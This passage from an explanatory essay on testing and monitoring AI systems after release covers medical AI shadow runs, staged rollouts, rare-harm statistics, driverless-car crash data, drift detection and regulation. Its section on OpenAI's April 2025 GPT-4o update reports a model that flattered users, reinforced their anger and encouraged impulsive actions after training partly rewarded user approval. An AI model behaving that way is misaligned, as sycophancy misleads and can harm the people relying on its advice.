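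Bramley and colleagues, some of whom work for the system's suppliers, did not follow up the patients in the shadow run and instead assumed that 1% had a visible cancer. The known cancers all came from X-rays that a radiologist had already reported as abnormal, so the 95.9% does not cover cancers that radiologists miss. Bramley and colleagues also estimate that 99.95% of unflagged X-rays show no cancer, but this figure is high partly because, under their assumption, 99% of all the X-rays show none.

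Even perfect flags might not have helped patients much. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues report the LungIMPACT trial of another product at five NHS trusts. They switched priority flags on or off at random from day to day and analysed 93,326 X-rays. The flags cut the median time for a radiologist's report from 47 hours to 34, according to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays*. But patients waited a median of 53 days for a CT scan either way. The median time to a cancer diagnosis was 44 days with the flags and 46 without, which was not a significant difference. The delays were in appointments and scans, which a shadow run of the flags would not have tested.

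AI was available in both arms, so the trial tested the priority queue and not AI's help in reading X-rays. In 53 patients with cancer, the AI had flagged an abnormality that the radiologist's report did not mention. These patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both the AI and the radiologist had found something. AI may therefore be more useful as a second reader than for sorting the queue, but a separate trial is needed to test this.

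Silent testing of AI is common in medicine, but it often reports only technical scores. Of 8,532 clinical AI studies in a US registry, 1,802 are silent evaluations, according to *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* examined 75 published silent trials and found that far more of them reported measures such as the AUROC than checked the output against the patient's actual condition. HealthDay (2026) reports that researchers could link only 2.5% of 1,357 AI devices authorised in the United States to registered prospective trials.

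### A small release that users liked

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 shows how a small release can miss a problem. OpenAI first tried the update in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product, and the small number of ChatGPT users who received it seemed to like it. OpenAI released it to everyone on 24 and 25 April. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. The new version flattered people, reinforced their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By 27 April, OpenAI had seen enough of this behaviour to change the model's instructions, and on 28 April it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

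OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and patterns of use. OpenAI had also used the thumbs ratings as an extra signal in training the update, so the test relied partly on the same kind of approval that the training had rewarded. Testing with ten times as many people would have measured that approval more precisely, but OpenAI still wouldn't have known whether the advice was good for users.

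Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and it gave more weight to users' ratings. It has since promised to block launches over such concerns even when A/B results look good. Evaluators need to test the combined update, because OpenAI suspects that several changes that each looked beneficial alone caused the problem together.

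When a team writes down its limits before a release, it is harder to explain away a warning later. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends separate thresholds for a warning and for a stop, along with a plan for restoring the previous version. *An AI-Assisted Tool to Predict Continuous Glucose Monitor Adherence in Children*, a trial protocol from Oman, applies the idea to groups of patients. Every six months, a committee will compare results by sex, age, region and method of taking insulin. If the tool does meaningfully worse for one group, the researchers will pause it for that group while they recalibrate it.

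The limits have to allow for the number of checks. Suppose a team tests a harmless update every day for ten days, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. If the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-0.95^{10}\approx40\%$$

so the team should either use a stricter daily limit or plan fewer checks. For a possible death or serious injury, it makes more sense to pause after a single case and investigate.

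Staged release worked better for OpenAI in 2026, when it gave a limited number of its own staff a model built for long tasks. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model failed in new ways that earlier tests had missed, but customers did not yet have it. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole tasks and then restored limited access.

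An AI system is easy to withdraw only while people can still work without it. If nurses have stopped checking prescriptions by hand because software does it, switching the software off leaves nobody checking. The Omani protocol therefore requires a plan for removing the tool without disrupting care. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of the field, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor and retire their models, so hospitals have few examples to learn from.

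### Why rare harms need monitoring

A small release is good at revealing common problems, but a few thousand uses say little about a harm that occurs once in 10,000. The calculation for the early audit at Penda Health works for any number n of independent uses. The 95% upper bound on the rate of harm p is the value at which the chance of seeing no harm falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

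To show with 95% confidence that harm occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 uses, evaluators need about 30,000 uses without harm. If harm occurs once, they need about 47,000 uses in total.

The calculation assumes that somebody notices and reports every harm. If users report only one in ten, 30,000 uses without a report show only that the true rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. The calculation also assumes that uses are independent, so repeated uses by the same few people add less evidence, as did patients of the same clinician in the Kenyan trial. A developer whose pilot produced no reports of harm therefore needs to keep counting harms after release.

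Driving shows how large the numbers can get. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation asked how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. People in the United States were dying in road crashes at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show that automated cars were no worse, they would have to drive

$$\frac{3}{1.09/100{,}000{,}000}\approx275\text{ million miles}$$

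without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years.

Researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, later compared 7.14 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers and found about 80% fewer reported injury crashes per mile. Human drivers had nearly three such crashes per million miles, or about 20 over the same distance, which is enough to detect a reduction of that size. Deaths are too rare to compare over that distance. Even with no deaths in 7.14 million miles, the upper bound on Waymo's death rate would be nearly 40 times the human rate. Waymo had passed 100 million driverless miles by late 2025, but human drivers would be expected to have only about one death over that distance, so the evidence on deaths is still much weaker than the evidence on injuries.

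### When records are not an evaluation

Waymo could make this comparison because it knew how far its cars had driven. Public records often lack that information. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines two US sources that people might use to rank automated cars.

California has required companies to report their test miles and their disengagements, which are the times the automated system stops driving during a test. But companies choose different roads and testing strategies, and the reports leave out driving in other states, on private roads and in simulation. A company that tests in difficult traffic can therefore look worse than one that tests in a quiet suburb. California has also changed its reporting rules, which complicates comparisons over time.

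The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, collects crash reports instead. These have no matching record of miles driven. Some companies learn about more of their crashes than others do, and several reports can describe the same crash. An evaluator would need to calculate

$$\text{crash rate}=\frac{\text{crashes reported}}{\text{share of crashes reported}\times\text{miles driven}}$$

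and then compare it with human drivers in similar conditions. In an invented example, each correction reverses the ranking.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes reported | 50 | 20 |
| Share of crashes reported | 100% | 50% |
| Miles driven | 10 million | 2 million |
| Crashes per million miles | 5 | 20 |
| Human crashes per million miles on the same roads | 4 | 25 |

Company B has fewer reports than Company A and four times the crash rate, but it drives in a busy city where people crash more often. Compared with local human drivers, Company B's cars crash 20% less often, while Company A's crash 25% more often.

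Lin and colleagues propose that evaluators state the claim first, then say which miles, conditions and comparison group it needs, how companies record events, and who can see the data. Their paper doesn't estimate any company's safety. Because companies usually hold the best data but also have an interest in the result, Lin and colleagues would keep them involved and have outsiders repeat the analysis where possible.

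Random checks can reduce the dependence on voluntary reports because nobody has to suspect a mistake or fill in an incident form. For AI that clears normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists check a random sample of them. If they check 3,000 and find nothing the AI missed, it probably misses something they would notice in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the X-rays it clears.

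### Detecting gradual change

Even accurate averages can hide a problem that affects only some users. In spring 2026, users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, complained for six weeks about its quality. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that these changes reached different parts of the traffic on different schedules, so users reported very different symptoms. *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a similar difficulty in August 2025, when Anthropic could not at first distinguish reports of three infrastructure bugs from the usual variation in feedback.

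If a fault raises the failure rate from 5% to 15% for a tenth of users, the overall rate rises only to 6%. The jump to 15% is obvious if the developer breaks the results down by version and feature. Otherwise, the developer needs a method that can detect a small, lasting rise in the overall rate.

One such method, the cumulative sum, adds up small excesses over time. If reviewers check 400 random outputs a week and x is the percentage that fail, they can calculate

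$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+x_t-5.5)$$

and investigate when S exceeds 4.4. The 5.5 lies halfway between the normal rate and the rate they want to detect. In a normal week S tends to fall back towards zero, but at a failure rate of 6% it grows by half a point a week on average. These settings would detect the rise after about nine weeks on average, with a false alarm roughly once in five years. A simpler rule that waits for one exceptionally bad week, with more than 8.3% failures, would give fewer false alarms but take about eight months.

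Smaller organisations have less data for monitoring a model. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports monthly results from a six-month silent run at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, which covered 1,052 admissions, or about 175 a month. If such a model is right 80% of the time, each month's accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so a real decline of 2 or 3 points could easily go unnoticed for months.

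Users can change too, even if the system stays the same. *CIRCLE*, the framework with the classroom chatbot, lists long-term skill retention among the effects worth tracking. To measure it, evaluators must test people without the system, because a teacher who has forgotten how to write a good quiz can still produce one with the chatbot's help.

A district could ask two groups of teachers to find errors in a quiz unaided at the start and end of the year. If chatbot users fall from 80% of errors found to 70%, and non-users fall from 80% to 77%, the chatbot accounts for

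$$(70-80)-(77-80)=-7\text{ percentage points}$$

provided that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is more plausible if the district assigned the chatbot at random. *CIRCLE* also warns against letting monitoring turn into continuous surveillance. Two short tests a year would reveal less about each teacher than a log of every message.

### Rules and consent

Patients in a shadow run usually don't have to give consent, because their care stays the same. The ethics boards that approved the EAGLE study waived consent, and the Manchester trusts treated their shadow run as a service evaluation that didn't need formal ethical approval. In the United States, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, such studies typically qualify for a faster ethics review, but the board must decide whether the system counts as a medical device.

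If a shadow run's hidden output points to a cancer that the doctors missed, keeping it hidden may harm the patient, but acting on it changes the trial's results. Evaluators can decide beforehand who will review urgent disagreements between the system and the doctors, and record every case in which that person intervenes.

Once a system affects people, the rules are stricter. Article 60 of the EU's AI Act allows companies to test certain high-risk systems, such as those for recruitment or education, in real conditions before putting them on the market. A national authority has to approve the company's test plan, and the test can normally last up to six months, with one possible extension of another six. Participants generally have to give informed consent and may leave without giving a reason. The company also has to be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Article 60 doesn't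 cover most changes to an ordinary chatbot, because the chatbot isn't a high-risk system.

Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data after release, throughout the system's life, following a written plan. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for both articles. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the main high-risk rules until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and August 2028 at the latest for products such as medical devices. The delay would also postpone most of Article 72's practical effect.

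The US Food and Drug Administration lets manufacturers of AI medical devices submit a "predetermined change control plan", which describes future updates and how they will be tested. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new application. The plan covers changes to the device, but hospitals change as well. *Transforming medical device clinical trials with agentic AI* cites a study of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals, where shifts in patients, admissions and laboratory tests made models' predictions meaningfully worse.

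### Experimenting on the public

Critics object that staged release turns the public into test subjects. The first users, many of whom never learn that they were in a test, bear the risk so that later users can have a safer product. Defenders usually reply that releasing an update to everyone at once is also an experiment, with more people at risk and no comparison group. If a fault harms 1 in 1,000 users, a release to 10,000 people harms about 10 before anyone can stop it, and a release to 10 million harms about 10,000.

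That reply works only if the update is coming out anyway. A developer can also keep testing it in a shadow run or not release it at all. If the update would help people, they lose that help during the delay, but the developer who weighs this loss usually profits from the release. This is a good reason to have someone outside the company approve tests that could cause serious harm.

Asking for volunteers, as OpenAI's proposed opt-in phase would do, answers part of the objection, but volunteers' results may not carry over to other users. A clear notice and a way to switch back seem sufficient for a change that people can easily undo, such as a new tone of voice. The case for asking users first is much stronger when the change affects medical advice.

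Consent is hardest to get from people who never chose to use the system. A pedestrian crossing in front of a driverless taxi can't decline it the way a passenger can. A city can first limit the taxis to quiet streets and low speeds, and publish their crash record before allowing them into busier areas. Residents can then object through the city government, although those who are outvoted still have to share the road with the taxis.
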